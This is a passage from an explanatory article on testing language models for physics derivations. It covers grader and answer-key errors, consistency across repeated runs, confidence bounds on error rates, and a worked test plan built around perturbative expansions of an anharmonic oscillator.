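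Graders make mistakes even with a good answer key. In GHOSTS, a 2023 dataset of ChatGPT's answers marked by human experts, a grader gave 5 out of 5 to an answer of 1/7 for an integral whose correct value is 1/8.

*TheoPhysEval* rechecked its answer key only where the model disagreed with it, which misses mistakes that the key and the model share. Gull and colleagues used a better procedure, in which three experts solved an example from each template by hand before they saw the key. The researchers also hid four faulty templates among the 30 that each expert reviewed, and every expert found all four. Checks by language models were much less thorough and had passed 147 of the 150 genuine templates. In the first round, most of the experts on the relevant panel rejected 15 of those.

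### Right once and right every time

A model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Occasional independent errors could explain this drop, because a model with a 3 per cent chance of failing each time would get five answers in a row right 86 per cent of the time.

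Gull and colleagues generated 15 problems from each template, and their results show why a group should measure consistency directly. The last column below gives the share of templates for which a model would solve all 15 problems if its failures were spread evenly and independently.

| Model | Average accuracy | Templates solved all 15 times | Expected from even, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
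| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 83% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 80.7% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51.3% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 4% |

Muse Glimmer 30B and GPT-5.4 mini have the same average accuracy, but GPT-5.4 mini fails at least once on many more templates. All five models are more consistent than the last column predicts, because their failures cluster in certain templates. A group that knows which kinds of problem cause failures can check those more closely.

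A model that makes these lapses may still have a method. Experts read 137 wrong answers by four models and attributed most of them to calculation slips. Only gpt-oss-20b made many conceptual errors.

### How many problems are enough

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 in *TheoPhysEval*, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 89 per cent to almost 100 for its true success rate.

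A model with a perfect test score can also still make errors. If it fails a fraction p of all problems of a certain kind, it gets n of them right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives a plausible upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n. After 50 problems without an error, the true error rate could still be about 6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 problems without an error.

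A group can choose among several test designs to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model's error rate is below 5 per cent.

| Problems | Wrong answers allowed | Chance that a model with a true error rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The shortest test is a poor choice because it would reject a very good model almost half the time. With any design, the group has to fix the numbers in advance, because the 95 per cent no longer holds if it keeps adding problems until the model passes.

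Repeated runs do not count as new problems. If a group runs m problems k times each, and ρ measures how strongly the results of runs on the same problem go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then the runs are worth about

mk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty problems run five times each, with ρ = 0.5, are worth about 33 results and not 100.

For paired problems, the pairs where the outcome changes provide the useful evidence. Suppose the group alters the notation and the outcome changes in ten pairs. If eight go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. For a split of nine and one, the figure is 2 per cent.

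### A test plan for perturbative expansions

Physicists often start from a problem they can solve exactly, add a small complication, and expand the answer in powers of its size λ. This is a good test because the calculation is routine, the conventions vary, and a computer can check the result.

A standard example is a particle in a spring-like potential with an extra term in x⁴. Suppose that the group writes this term as (λ/4)x⁴, in units where the mass, the frequency and Planck's constant ħ all equal 1. The lowest energy without the extra term is ½. The first-order correction is the average of x⁴/4 in the lowest state, which is 3/16. The second-order correction adds up the effects of the higher states:

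E₂ = −Σ |Vₙ₀|²/(Eₙ − E₀).

Here Vₙ₀ measures how strongly the extra term connects state n to the lowest state, and Eₙ − E₀ is the energy gap between them. Only two states contribute. They have V₂₀ = 3√2/8 with a gap of 2, and V₄₀ = √6/8 with a gap of 4. This gives −9/64 − 3/128 = −21/128, so

E = ½ + 3λ/16 − 21λ²/128 + …

Another common convention writes the extra term as λx⁴, which makes the coefficients 3/4 and −21/8. A model that gave those numbers here would be making a strong-prior error. Setting λ to zero would not reveal it, but a numerical calculation would. The group can compute the energy for a small λ without using the expansion, then subtract the series from it. When λ is halved, the remainder should shrink by a factor of about eight. If the second-order coefficient is wrong, it will shrink by a factor of only about four, and if the first-order one is wrong, by about two.

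This example is too famous to use as a test problem, but the group can build a test around problems like it.

1. Fix the model version, reasoning setting, tools and output limit, and decide how to count blank answers. These choices matter. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 85.2 to 96.9 per cent in the tests by Gull and colleagues. GLM-5.3 ranked seventh of eleven when its 99 blank answers counted as wrong and first when they did not count.
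2. Write a program that generates 124 new problems with random combinations of extra terms and energy levels, in the group's own notation. The program should calculate each answer from the formulas and confirm it numerically. Two members of the group then solve 12 of the problems by hand before seeing the key, after a colleague has put errors into four of those answers.
3. Run the model once on each problem and compare every coefficient exactly. Allow at most two wrong answers.
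4. Choose 40 of the problems and make two more versions of each, one with renamed symbols and one with λ/24 in place of λ/4. Run all three versions five times, which takes 600 runs. Note every wrong answer that matches another common convention.
5. Pick 30 correct answers at random and have an expert read the working. If none contains a false or unsupported step that the answer depends on, the true rate of such cases is probably below 10 per cent. If each takes 20 minutes, this is ten hours' work.
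6. Add 29 problems in which two states have the same energy. A gap in the formula for E₂ can then be zero, and the solver has to use a different method. A model that fills in the usual template will fail here. If it makes no mistakes, its error rate on such problems is probably below 10 per cent.

An LLM judge can check the rest of the working if it first performs well on the 30 derivations the expert has read and on 20 planted errors, half of which combine a wrong rule with correct numbers.

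The table gives a rule for later work. Its thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a group should tighten them if a mistake would have serious consequences. Every result still needs the numerical check.

| Outcome of the test | Human checking of later derivations |
|---|---|
| At most 2 of 124 answers wrong, no serious faults in the working, no clear drop on altered versions | Read one in ten, and every derivation that goes into a publication |
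| At most 2 wrong, but serious faults in the working | Use a result only after the numerical check, and derive it again by hand before publishing or extending it |
| At most 2 wrong, but a clear drop when the convention changes | Check the conventions and the first and last lines of every derivation, and read one in ten in full |
| 3 to 12 wrong | Read every line of every derivation |
| More than 12 wrong | Use the output only for ideas |
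| Any failure on states with equal energies | Do those problems by hand, whatever the other results |

If more than one row applies, the group should follow the strictest. With 12 wrong answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 15 per cent. The one-in-ten readings also serve as a continuing test. Thirty readings without a serious fault would again put the rate of such faults below about 10 per cent. Two faults in the first ten would be a reason to go back to reading everything. A new model version or a new kind of expansion needs a new test.
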